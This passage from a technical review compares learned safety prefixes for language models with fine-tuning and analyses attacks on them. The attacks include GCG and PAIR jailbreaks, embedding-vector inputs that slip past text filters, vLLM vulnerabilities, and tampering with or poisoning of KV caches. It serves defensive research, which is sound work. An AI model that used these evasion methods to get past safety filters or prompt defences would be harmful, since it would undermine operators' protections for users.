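| StruQ, full fine-tuning | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 0.51 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 37.4 | 28.7 |

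Five vectors defended against hand-written injections about as well as changing the model's weights did, and far better than written defences. With the vectors, attacks on TaskTracker succeeded 0.24% of the time, and the model's ordinary answers were almost as good as before.

The GCG column comes from a much harder test on 208 tasks. The attacker adds a suffix to the injected instruction to make the model start its answer with a particular word. Chen and colleagues gave this attacker the five vectors and computed the gradients through them, which makes the attack white-box and adaptive. The attack almost always worked on the undefended models, and DefensiveToken halved its success rate to 48.8%.

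Running GCG this way is realistic for the four open models, especially since Chen and colleagues propose publishing the vectors too. But GCG is only one search method, and a better one might succeed more often.

The average also hides large differences between models. The next table shows the GCG results for each.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Falcon3 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
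| None | 94.7 | 96.2 | 94.2 | 95.7 |
| DefensiveToken | 37.5 | 24.6 | 59.4 | 73.6 |
| StruQ, LoRA | 4.8 | 10.1 | 73.1 | 65.4 |
| StruQ, full fine-tuning | 2.9 | 17.3 | 48.8 | 46.2 |
| SecAlign, LoRA | 1.9 | 1.0 | 81.7 | 64.9 |

Full fine-tuning beat DefensiveToken on every model. The two LoRA defences beat DefensiveToken by a wide margin on the Llama models and by less than nine points on Qwen2.5, but both did worse than it on Falcon3. LoRA's average advantage of about ten points therefore does not hold for every model. On Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, GCG attacks succeeded against every defence at least 46% of the time, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice between a soft prompt and LoRA.

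TextGrad's prompt for Llama 3 held GCG's success rate to 31.6%, compared with 37.5% for DefensiveToken, but it made the model's answers to ordinary instructions much worse. On SEP, the judge preferred these answers to the undefended Llama 3's only 1.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

### The number, position and size of the vectors

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of vectors, using hand-written injections on the same 208 tasks. One vector was nearly enough for the Llama models, where it cut attack success to below 1%. On Falcon3, one vector only reduced attack success from 85% to 70%, while five reduced it to 5%. Twenty reduced it to 0.5% but made the model's answers somewhat worse. On Qwen2.5, attack success was 93% with no vectors, 39% with one and 1% with five. None of these tests used GCG, so they don't show whether five is also the best number against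 an attacker who searches for an effective injection.

The vectors have to come at the start of the input to preserve answer quality. When the researchers trained five vectors for the end of Llama 3.1's input, no injection succeeded, but the share of preferred answers fell from 29% to 5%. These models read from left to right, so later tokens can attend to vectors at the start, not the reverse, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Vectors at the end can't affect how the model represents the instruction and the data. They can only affect the answer, which may be why they damage it.

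The trained vectors are much larger than those of ordinary words. On Llama 3.1, the average 1-norm (the sum of the absolute values of a vector's numbers) is 4,332 for the five trained vectors and 34 for the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues take this as a hint that no ordinary tokens could do the same job, but size alone is weak evidence because Llama models rescale every vector to a standard size before computing attention. Most of the size was also there before training. Each vector starts as 4,096 random numbers from a standard normal distribution, whose absolute values average about 0.8, so its starting 1-norm is around 3,270.

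Starting from random numbers worked better than starting from text. With a single vector, attack success was 0.5% from a random start and 7.7% from the embedding of a space. With 20 vectors, both random numbers and a written safety instruction led to 0%, but the written start lowered the share of preferred answers from 29.0% to 25.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that large starting values help training find a good solution. With five vectors, a learning rate ten times lower left attack success at 24%. At the recommended settings, training was fairly stable, and five runs from different random numbers gave between 1.5% and 4.2% on SEP.

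### Why a prefix may trail a change to the weights

The limit on a single attention head may be one reason DefensiveToken does worse than full fine-tuning under GCG. To resist an injection, the model should presumably give less weight to the injected instruction and more to the user's. A prefix can't do this in the first layer and can do it only indirectly in later ones. StruQ with LoRA changed the matrices that produce values and queries. A query is the vector that the current position compares with each key to compute a score, so changing how queries are produced could shift attention away from the injection in any layer.

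An experiment with SecAlign's loss offers some support. When Chen and colleagues used it to train soft prompts on Llama 3.1, hand-written injections stopped working, but the share of preferred answers fell from 29.1% to 18.7% with a one-vector prompt. LoRA gave the same security with a share of 27.5%. They conclude that a few vectors can't learn this harder objective. However, the share was 26.8% with five vectors and 19.6% with 20, which looks more like unstable training than a simple lack of capacity.

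The results for individual models also fit the hypothesis poorly. All four models have attention heads with the same limit, yet the five vectors beat both LoRA defences on Falcon3. The number of trained parameters is a much simpler explanation for the gap on the Llama models. LoRA trained roughly 27 million parameters on an eight-billion-parameter model, or 0.34% of the weights, while DefensiveToken trained about 20,000. A fair test would compare the two under GCG with the same number of trained parameters.

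A long input might also dilute a prefix's effect, and the prompts in InjecAgent are very long. DefensiveToken did relatively poorly there, averaging 5.2% against 0.6% for full fine-tuning. But most of that average comes from Qwen2.5, at 15.8%. On Llama 3.1, DefensiveToken's 0.6% was better than both versions of StruQ. The tool-calling format is also far from the training data, which could hurt a prefix whatever the input length.

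### Moving harmful requests towards refusal

Research on jailbreaks began with the written safety prompts that companies already used. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined how such prompts affect the internal states of eight chat models with seven billion parameters. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in matched pairs that shared a verb, so that format and length would not reveal which questions were harmful, and compared each model's internal state at the last input token. Harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably help. Instead, it moved the internal states for both kinds of question in a direction that made refusal more likely, which explains why safety prompts also cause models to refuse harmless questions.

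Their method, Directed Representation Optimization (DRO), turns the written prompt into trainable vectors and moves the two kinds of question in opposite directions. It first uses PCA to reduce the internal states to four dimensions and fits a function f that is higher where the model refuses more often. For each question, let d be the change in f when the trained vectors replace the original prompt. With σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), the main part of the loss is

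− log σ(d) for a harmful question, and − log σ(−d) for a harmless one.

If training raises f by 2, the loss is 0.13 for a harmful question and 2.13 for a harmless one. A second term of the same form preserves the difference between harmful and harmless questions, and a third penalizes changes outside the four dimensions. The third term was essential for keeping the model's ordinary answers good.

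DRO worked well against plain harmful requests. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, was 49.4% with no prompt, 10.3% with a written prompt and 1.4% with DRO. DRO also reduced false refusals of new harmless questions to 2.0%, from 7.1% with the written prompt. Ordinary prompt tuning on the same 200 questions resulted in 6.8% compliance and poorer general answers than DRO.

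The test against GCG was much weaker and is limited evidence about the defence, because the attack added so little to plain requests. Zheng and colleagues built the adversarial suffixes on one model, Llama 2, and reused them on all eight, so the attacker didn't know about the learned prompt. Compliance averaged 3.1% with DRO and 54.1% with no prompt, but the latter was less than five points above the rate for plain requests. On Llama 2 itself, the suffixes worked 2% of the time.

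In that test, Llama 2 complied with 2% of the attacked requests when it had no safety prompt and with 27% when it had an ordinary soft prompt trained on safe behaviour. An ordinary soft prompt can thus undo some of a model's safety training even when developers intend it to make the model safer.

DRO's trained vectors stay close to the words they started from, unlike DefensiveToken's, which are large and far from any word. When Zheng and colleagues searched for the vocabulary entry nearest to each DRO vector, they almost always recovered the original word. Only six of 24 trained prompts differed at all, and those only slightly. A safety prefix therefore does not need vectors like DefensiveToken's, at least when it has to sharpen a refusal the model can already give.

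### A safety prefix made of real words

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, built the attacker into training. Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT) produces 15 ordinary tokens, so it is not a soft prompt, although it does the same job. The training program alternates between two GCG searches. One updates a 20-token suffix to make the model comply with 25 harmful requests. The other updates the 15-token prefix to minimise

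α × (error on ordinary questions) + (1 − α) × (error on refusing the attacked requests).

The prefix usually reads as gibberish, but it can be added to the input of any model that accepts text. A prefix trained on two open models reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack on GPT-4 from 34% to 2%. In PAIR, another language model keeps rewriting the request. The prefix also lowered GPT-4's score on a ten-point conversation test from 9.32 to 8.77.

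Mo and colleagues tested PAT against attackers who did not know about it and attackers who knew the defence and had the model's parameters. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. AutoDAN searches for adversarial text that reads more naturally than GCG's. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to write the attacks.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B, no defence | Vicuna, defence hidden | Vicuna, defence known | Llama 2 7B, no defence | Llama 2, defence hidden | Llama 2, defence known |
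|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| AutoDAN | 72 | 5 | 37 | 20 | 2 | 9 |
| PAIR | 79 | 1 | 21 | 60 | 1 | 15 |
| TAP | 55 | 2 | 18 | 47 | 1 | 13 |

When attackers knew the defence, their average success rate rose from about 2% to 25% on Vicuna and from 1% to 12% on Llama 2. PAT still helped in every case, but most of the near-zero figures depended on attackers not knowing about it. Mo and colleagues argue that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge is an ideal rather than a practical goal, because developers can keep their prefixes and models secret. That may be reasonable for a closed service, but it is less so for Vicuna and Llama 2, whose weights anyone can download.

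PAT consists of real tokens, so learned continuous inputs can't explain why it does worse against an informed attacker. Its results also cast doubt on Chen and colleagues' explanation of why DefensiveToken beat the written defences. They credit the freedom of continuous vectors, but the only written defence they optimised, TextGrad, used a language model's feedback rather than gradients. PAT shows that a gradient search can find fairly effective text. It cut GCG's success rate by three quarters on Vicuna, compared with about half for DefensiveToken, though the two figures concern different models and kinds of attack.

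Mo and colleagues also independently tested DRO. When attackers didn't know about the defence, GCG succeeded 2% of the time on Vicuna, in line with Zheng and colleagues' result. But AutoDAN succeeded 22% of the time, PAIR 12% and TAP 14%, so resistance to reused GCG suffixes evidently did not carry over to other attacks. On Llama 2, none of the five attacks they tried succeeded more than 3% of the time against DRO.

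### Patches that imitate a safer model

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, propose using soft prompts as security updates between major releases of a model. Each patch has 50 vectors, which for Llama 2 7B amount to 204,800 parameters, or 0.003% of the model's total.

The vendor needs a safer model to imitate, but only its answers, not its weights. Training first makes the patched model reproduce the safer model's answers. It then uses direct preference optimisation, which compares a good answer y₁ from the safer model with a bad answer y₂ from the original one:

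− log σ( β [ log (p⁺(y₁) / p(y₁)) − log (p⁺(y₂) / p(y₂)) ] ).

Here p⁺ is the probability that the patched model produces a given answer, and p is the probability without the patch. The loss falls as the patch raises the good answer's probability relative to the bad one's. Arif and colleagues keep only pairs with a clear difference in safety and discard those where even the better answer is unsafe.

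When tested on prompts that tend to produce offensive text, a patch reduced the share of prompts that led Llama 2 to a toxic continuation from 92.5% to 18.3%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 45.7% to 45.1%. On Aya-23, toxicity dropped to 1.7%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. In a comparison on Llama 2, a patch reduced toxicity scores by 69%, the same as rank-1 LoRA, while rank-16 LoRA reduced them by 73%. The gap between soft prompts and LoRA is thus small on prompts not designed to beat the defence, as it was for DefensiveToken.

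Arif and colleagues also tried jailbreaks on three other models, using PAIR, a simplified form of GCG and a set of templates from the web. All three attacks succeeded 100% of the time without the patch and 0% with it. They describe these attacks as adaptive. PAIR does adapt to the model's replies, but they allowed it only five queries, and they don't specify whether the GCG suffix search had access to the patch's vectors. The starting models were also deliberately too compliant, so the 100% success rate is weak evidence that the attacks were strong. When DefensiveToken was tested against a GCG attacker who had its vectors, the attack success rate was far above 0%. A careful rerun with the patch's vectors in the gradient calculation would probably find some successful attacks too.

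It is also unclear how best to initialize the vectors before training. In one method, starting from a short written instruction instead of random numbers raised the share of prompts without toxic output from 34% to 82%, but Chen and colleagues found that random numbers worked better. The two methods use different losses, data and numbers of vectors, so neither result gives a general rule.

### Soft prompts for image generators

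Safety prefixes also work outside chatbots. *PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained soft prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open text-to-image model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the text. The researchers collected prompts that produced unsafe images and edited each image into a safe version. They trained one vector for each of four categories (sexual, violent, political and disturbing), so that the model would remove noise accurately when the target was the safe image and badly when it was the unsafe one. They also trained on harmless prompts and their images, which kept ordinary use intact.

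At run time, the method appends all the vectors to the user's text. The average share of unsafe images fell from 39.2% to 5.8%, with almost no extra delay. Unsafe political images remained the hardest to prevent, at 12.2%. Unlike many filters, which return a black or blurred image, the method usually produced a realistic safe one.

Yuan and colleagues tested PromptGuard on prompts from two earlier methods for getting past filters, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion. The share of unsafe images averaged 60.5% without protection and 2.4% with PromptGuard. But these attacks were not aimed at the soft prompt, and an attacker who had its vectors could include them when searching for prompts that get past it. There is reason to expect such a search to find some, because Stable Diffusion's text encoder reads from left to right, so vectors at the end can't alter how it represents the words before them.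 The image model still receives the user's original words, along with the safety vectors meant to counteract them.

Anyone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can leave out PromptGuard's vectors, so PromptGuard can protect a hosted service but can't make the public model safe.

### The trade-off with false refusals

None of these methods gives a single correct level of caution. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, designed a loss that lets the developer choose one. Let a be the model's internal state at the last input token without the safety instruction, and b the state with it. They measure the instruction's influence by

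s = (b · a) / (a · a).

If a = (2, 0) and b = (3, 1), then s = 6/4 = 1.5, so the instruction stretches the state by half along its original direction. Training minimises

− (average of s² on harmful requests) + ρ × (average of (1 − s²)² on harmless ones).

The first term strengthens the instruction on harmful requests. The second pulls s towards 1 on harmless requests, where the instruction should have no effect, and ρ sets the balance between the two terms. The instruction can still have an effect when s = 1, since b = (2, 1) also gives s = 1 although the state has moved. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this and report that in practice a and b point in nearly the same direction.

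They tried the loss on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, training either vectors or real tokens. They also reran DRO with a similar weight ρ on harmless requests. The table shows some of the results, as percentages, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Safety prompt | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Written instruction | 13.8 | 19.6 |
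| Safety Operator, all vectors trained, ρ = 10 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Safety Operator, ten vectors added to the text, ρ = 2,000 | 9.1 | 20.9 |
| Safety Operator, real tokens added to the text, ρ = 5 | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| DRO, ρ = 0 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| DRO, ρ = 5 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| DRO, ρ = 500 | 21.9 | 11.9 |

With ρ = 0, DRO stopped almost every harmful answer, but it also refused most harmless requests. Moderate values of ρ did better than the written instruction in both columns. Real tokens did nearly as well as continuous vectors, which again suggests that the training objective matters more than whether the prompt is made of words.

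DRO at ρ = 5 beat the Safety Operator in both columns, but its improvements were less reliable. Of the DRO versions that looked better than the written instruction during training, 64% still did on new requests, compared with 91% for the Safety Operator's trained vectors. The table overstates how well both methods work, because the researchers picked the best of many versions by their results on these same requests.

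These were plain harmful requests, with no attacker trying to get around the prompt. Training with a loss that raises s on such requests does not guarantee that s will stay high on text chosen to lower it. GCG can search for adversarial text using any measurable target, and an attacker who has the model and the prompt could easily use s.

### Removing, combining and replacing prefixes

Unlike fine-tuning, safety prefixes are easy to leave out, so a developer can use them only for risky inputs. They also reduced answer quality less than full fine-tuning in tests by Chen and colleagues, where fine-tuning lowered the average share of preferred answers from 29.8% to 28.1%. For a company that would otherwise have no defence, the prefixes are clearly worthwhile, because they halve GCG's success rate and stop almost all hand-written injections with practically no loss of answer quality.

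Some of these advantages over LoRA are smaller than they appear. Arif and colleagues trained a patch in 1.7 hours and a rank-1 LoRA in 2.0 hours. They measured a delay of 2.5% with the patch and over 20% with LoRA. However, an operator who doesn't need to switch the defence off can avoid that delay by merging LoRA into the model's weights.

Combining patches is harder than the comparison with software suggests. On Llama 2, Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxicity and another against gender bias. The average of the two patches' vectors did not prevent toxic output on any test prompt. Training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias worked better, but the share of prompts with toxic output still rose from 43% to 58%, even with old examples mixed into the new training. After a third round, on refusing harmful requests, that share reached 85%. A vendor who fixes one problem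 therefore has to retest all the earlier fixes. Adding vectors worked better in PromptGuard, where a fifth one, for self-harm, reduced unsafe images in that category from 14.5% to 10.3% with little effect on harmless images.

Distributing small updates also lets attackers tamper with them, and a malicious patch can change the model as much as a helpful one. Because the underlying model stays frozen, it isn't clear how much new vectors help once someone has found an adversarial text that works. Chen and colleagues trained five sets of vectors for Llama 3.1, but used them only to measure how much results varied on hand-written injections. Building GCG suffixes against one set and testing them on the other four would show whether replacing the vectors stops an attack.

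## Attacks that enter as vectors or stored model state

GCG can only build its attacks from tokens in the model's vocabulary. An attacker with deeper access may be able to send vectors directly to the model or change model state that the server has stored from earlier requests. Whether these attacks are possible depends mainly on how the operator runs the model, and very little on how the soft prompt was trained.

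### Choosing words and choosing points

LLaMA-7B's vocabulary limits a 20-token message to about 10⁹⁰ possibilities. An attacker who supplies vectors can also use all the points between the embeddings of those messages.

Vectors are also much easier to search than text. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. An attacker who controls the vectors can make that change, compute a new gradient and repeat, but one who writes text has to jump to another row of the embedding table, which is usually so far away that the prediction is unreliable.

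Suppose an embedding is a single number e, and a classifier's harm score is s(e) = (e − 1.4)². The attacker wants a low score. The vocabulary has three tokens, at −0.5, 1 and 2.2, and the message uses the one at 1, which scores 0.16. The slope there is −0.8, so the attacker should increase e. An attacker who can supply vectors can set e to 1.4, which scores 0. An attacker limited to text has to switch tokens, and the only token in that direction is at 2.2. A linear estimate from the slope gives that token a score of 0.16 − 0.8 × 1.2 = −0.8, but its true score is 0.64. The token at −0.5 scores 3.61, so neither replacement lowers the score, even though an embedding that defeats the classifier is only 0.4 away from the original token.

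GCG, a text attack, uses gradients only to suggest replacement words and then has to run the model to see which work. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) found that, on open models, attacks through the embeddings overcame safety training more efficiently than text attacks or fine-tuning did.

### Who can supply vectors

To use this route, an attacker must either control the process that runs the model or reach an interface that accepts vectors. Anyone who downloads an open model controls that process and can leave out a safety prefix, so the only remaining defense is the training in the model's own weights. Attacks on a learned prompt through vectors are therefore mainly a concern for hosted services.

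A service that accepts only text blocks this route, even if it uses soft prompts internally. The server adds its own learned vectors, but the user's text always becomes rows from the embedding table. An attacker who has computed an effective adversarial vector offline still needs a token with the same effect, and there may not be one. In the example above, the token closest to 1.4 is the one the attacker started with.

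An attacker who can submit images has more freedom than one limited to text, but less than one who can choose the language model's input vectors directly. An image encoder turns each picture into vectors for the model. The attacker can adjust the pixels in very small steps, but can only produce vectors that the encoder can output.

### vLLM's vector input

Petrov and colleagues mentioned calls for model services to accept embeddings. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, now accepts them. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes two ways to send them. In the chat interface, vectors can appear in any message, including the system message, and the server adds the usual markers around them. In the completions interface, the caller has to include any system prompt and role markers in the vectors because the server adds nothing.

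An input filter that reads text cannot check the parts of a prompt that arrive as vectors. If users can call the completions interface directly, they also decide whether the model receives the operator's written instructions. The output filter still works because the model's answer is text.

The feature is off unless the operator sets a flag, which carries the warning "Only enable this flag for trusted users!" NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar option that runs on vLLM and needs the same flag. This option includes a proxy that validates requests, converts text into vectors and forwards them to the model server. If only the proxy can reach the server, end users can supply text but not their own vectors.

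### Four software flaws

The feature has already caused security problems, though none of them involved fooling a model. In November 2025, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published an entry on a flaw in how vLLM loaded vectors sent by users. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, the server did not check incoming data well enough, so a malformed file could corrupt its memory, crash it and potentially let an attacker run code on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

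Version 0.11.1, which the NVD entry lists as the fix, only turned the feature off by default, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026). An operator who updated and then turned it back on could still suffer crashes. Version 0.13.0 added the missing validation. In June 2026 the gap received its own entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), which lists memory corruption as another possible result.

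OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026) later described a separate way to crash the server by sending vector input to some kinds of model. In August, NVD's *CVE-2026-73557 Detail* (2026) reported that a timing problem in the new validation could still let malformed data through.

| Flaw | Published | Versions affected | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-62164 | November 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1 | crash, potentially code execution |
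| CVE-2026-56340 | June 2026 | 0.10.2 to before 0.13.0 | crash, potentially memory corruption |
| CVE-2026-55514 | July 2026 | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | crash with some models |
| CVE-2026-73557 | August 2026 | 0.20.2rc0 to before 0.26.0 | limited disruption of service |

The last flaw has a severity of 6.3, on a newer version of the scale, and is rated as having no effect on the confidentiality or integrity of data. The worst of the problem therefore seems to be over for operators who keep vLLM up to date, though that took nine months and several releases. The August entry applied only to servers with vector input enabled, so operators who don't need the feature have a good reason to leave it off.

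Unlike an attack that misleads a classifier, an attack on these flaws does its damage while the server is loading the malformed data, before the model has computed anything. The choice between a soft prompt and LoRA makes no difference, and a correct patch removes the flaw completely. An adversarial vector is well-formed data, with the right length and valid numbers. The model processes it as designed but produces the wrong verdict. A program can check whether data is malformed, but there is no comparable check for whether a vector will mislead the model.

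A harmful message that causes the filter to misclassify it gets through once. But someone who can run code on the server could presumably read or replace the soft prompt, or switch the filter off.

An operator could add a stricter check that rejects vectors that are unusually large or far from every token embedding. This would limit attackers but also block some legitimate soft prompts, such as DefensiveToken's, whose vectors are over a hundred times the size of ordinary embeddings. Accepting only exact rows of the embedding table would be equivalent to accepting only text. It would be more practical to keep a list of approved soft prompts on the server and let users select one by name.

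### State that the server keeps

An attacker can also interfere with vectors after the model has computed them. The server stores a prompt's keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new word of the answer. In a model that reads from left to right, the keys and values for the opening of a prompt don't depend on what comes later. If thousands of requests start with the same system prompt, the server can therefore compute that prompt's keys and values once and reuse the same copy for every request.

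vLLM has done this by default since version 0.6.0. It stores the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, a block takes up

16 tokens × 36 layers × 2 (key and value) × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 2.25 MiB.

A learned prefix consists of the same kind of data as the server's key-value cache, and so does a soft prompt once the server has cached it. An attacker who can change the cache can therefore change the behaviour of a safety prefix without modifying the file it came from.

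### Flipping one bit in a shared prefix

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, studied the smallest possible change of this kind. Rowhammer is a hardware attack in which a program accesses memory so intensively that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program. Researchers have demonstrated it on some graphics cards. Someone renting part of a card might therefore be able to corrupt a prompt that is stored on it and shared by many users.

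They simulated the hardware attack by changing bits in software, which produces the same error, and measured the effects. Each trial had four steps.

1. Send a group of requests that start with the same system prompt of about 103 tokens, so that vLLM caches its state.
2. Send them again and record the answers. The model always picks the most likely next word, so without interference the answers are identical every time.
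3. Flip one bit of one randomly chosen value in the cached system prompt.
4. Send the requests once more and compare.

The cache stores each number in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit is flipped. Flipping the highest fraction bit of 0.75 gives 0.5 and flipping the sign bit gives −0.75, but flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 2.6 × 10³⁸.

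In 2,400 trials on Qwen3-8B, flipping a bit in 13 of the 16 positions almost always left the answers readable, though often different. For example, a list of chemical elements included oxygen instead of helium. The share of requests with a changed answer ranged from 20% for the lowest fraction bit to 92% for the highest exponent bit. The output was nonsense in 176 trials, 127 of which involved the highest exponent bit.

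Requests with a different system prompt were unaffected in all 120 trials that tested this. The rate of changed answers stayed the same over 100 further requests per flip (24,000 in total on two models), because vLLM never rewrites a finished block while it remains in the cache.

A single bit flip usually has little effect at first. If the changed value receives 1% of a head's attention, going from 0.75 to 0.5 shifts the head's output by only 0.0025. A shift this small changes the next word only when two candidates are nearly tied, but once one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too.

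### Changed answers and wrong answers

A changed answer may still be correct, so these rates overstate the harm. In a follow-up, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) flipped either the highest fraction bit or the sign bit at 30 random places and checked whether correct answers became wrong. The table shows the results for the fraction bit, and those for the sign bit were nearly the same.

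| Task | Correct answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |

The harm fell almost entirely on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each trivia question without any flip. The 11% of questions with at least one wrong answer accounted for all of the harm. The 59% figure is somewhat too high because the scoring program counted some reworded answers as wrong. By the researchers' own reading, it should be 47%.

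In a fourth task, closer to what a safety prefix does, the shared system prompt told the model not to give medical advice, and the test questions asked for it. Flips in the fraction bit changed 17% of the refusals, but changing only which requests the server processed together had the same effect. One random flip evidently doesn't make the model ignore a written rule, although in 12 of 2,670 cases the model began with the required refusal and then made a medical claim. All 12 involved the same two questions, so the rate could be quite different for another set.

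These were cached system prompts made of ordinary text. Nobody seems to have measured whether a learned prefix is more or less fragile. It might be more fragile because the whole defence depends on a few vectors.

### How realistic the bit flips are

The full attack works only if the attacker can run code on the same graphics card as the victim, the card has a type of memory known to be vulnerable, and nothing detects the flip. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that researchers have shown some of the steps separately, but nobody has placed a flip in a long-lived shared prompt. Nobody has shown Rowhammer flips on cards with high-bandwidth memory either, which most large data-centre accelerators use. vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed patch in April 2026 because they found the threat implausible in current deployments.

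That judgement seems reasonable for now. The researchers themselves rate the severity at 5.3 out of 10, and only 2.5 excluding flips that make the output collapse. But the available protections add little overhead and would also catch accidental memory errors.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect two. In one test on an affected card, it detected 94 errors for every one it missed. NVIDIA recommends turning it on, though some cloud providers leave it off to save memory and avoid a slowdown.

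The proposed patch computes a checksum of each block when the server caches it and verifies the block against that checksum before every reuse. If the block has changed, the server discards it and computes it again. In tests, this caught all 120 injected flips with no false alarms. Throughput was 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, a difference within the noise. However, the test machine handled one request at a time, and its CPU and GPU shared a single memory. On an ordinary server, every check would have to copy the block between two memories, so the slowdown would be greater.

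A learned prefix is easier to protect than cached text in one respect, because its correct values are known once training ends. The developer can publish a signed checksum with the file, and the operator can check both the file and the loaded copy against it. This detects changes made after signing, but not if someone poisoned the prefix earlier.

### Reusing state in the wrong context

A checksum also can't help when the state was wrong from the start. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which ordinary requests can produce such a state without hardware access.

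Their argument compares two ways of reusing a cache. With exact-prefix reuse, the server reuses stored state only if the new prompt matches the old one token for token from the beginning. In a left-to-right model, the keys and values at a position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If the first S tokens are the same, then the stored state for those tokens equals what the server would compute from scratch:

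K̃₁…K̃ₛ = K₁…Kₛ and Ṽ₁…Ṽₛ = V₁…Vₛ,

where the tilde marks the stored version. It makes no difference who sent the earlier request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can only send text can't use this kind of cache to influence someone else's answer.

Exact matches are rare in some applications, such as systems that insert retrieved documents in varying order. Position-independent reuse therefore stores the state of each chunk of text and reuses it wherever that chunk appears, even if the preceding text differs. This is much faster, but the reused state no longer equals the state the model would compute from the full text, because from the second layer on, a token's keys and values depend on earlier tokens through attention.

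Suppose a token with the value 4 divides its attention equally between itself and one earlier token. The head outputs 2 if the earlier token has the value 0, and 7 if it has the value 10. The next layer computes its keys and values from that output, so a server that stores the state from the second context and reuses it in the first continues with 7 instead of 2, even though the chunk's words are the same in both.

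An attacker can exploit this if the server shares its cache among users. They get the service to process a widely used document after their own text, which then influences the document's stored state. The victim's prompt contains nothing suspicious, so a filter that reads only the prompt won't detect the attack.

The attack made Llama 3.1 8B give the attacker's chosen wrong answer to all 200 questions when 30% of the context came from the cache. Systems of this kind usually recompute a small share of the reused tokens to preserve quality. When CacheBlend, one such method, recomputed a tenth of them, the attack still succeeded 89% of the time. Even without an attack, position-independent reuse lowered accuracy on the same questions from 73% to 58%, or to 68% with CacheBlend.

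The attack was much less precise when the researchers prepared it on one model and used it on another. Against Llama 3.3 70B, it changed the answer about 75% of the time but produced the attacker's chosen answer about 37% of the time. The attacker must also act before honest users' requests cache the document. Those requests have probably already cached the most popular documents, and few people will reuse an obscure one.

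### Recomputation and isolation

Recomputing more of the reused state weakens the attack but increases overhead. The table compares two ways of choosing which tokens to recompute. One combines the rules of existing systems, and the other picks the tokens that receive the most attention from the user's question. The table gives overhead relative to the first figure in the second row.

| Share of reused tokens recomputed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
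|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules: cost | 1.00 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 3.53 |
| Existing rules: attack success | 73.0% | 54.5% | 29.0% | 11.5% |
| Most attention: cost | 1.15 | 2.06 | 2.97 | 4.02 |
| Most attention: attack success | 49.5% | 35.5% | 22.5% | 13.0% |

Even with 80% recomputed, when little of the speed advantage remains, the attack works more than a tenth of the time. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who plan for recomputation succeed more often. A simpler defence than recomputation would be to process each document on its own before caching it, with no user's text in front, because the attack depends on what came before the chunk. Zhang and colleagues say their attack is less applicable to systems that already do this.

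Another solution is to stop sharing state between users who don't trust each other. vLLM lets an operator add a cache salt, a value that becomes part of the key the server uses to look up a block. Requests with different salts never share blocks. Using one salt per user limits any damage to that user, but the server must compute the common system prompt separately for each one. Using one salt per company reduces this repeated computation but leaves colleagues exposed to each other.

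The claim that exact-prefix reuse is safe assumes that nobody changes the memory, for example by flipping a bit, and that two different prompts can't receive the same lookup key. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite earlier work in which such collisions made a request read another prompt's state. The claim also covers only the correctness of answers. Shared caches can still leak information, because a prompt that is already in the cache gets a faster reply.

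Cache software can also have ordinary security flaws. *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (The Hacker News, 2026) described a critical flaw in October 2026 in LMCache, a caching layer that offers position-independent reuse. Anyone who could reach one of its server processes over the network could run code on it, and no fix existed at the time. The flaw is unrelated to attention or reused context, and the immediate remedy is to keep the process off any reachable network address.

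### What changes when the prefix is learned

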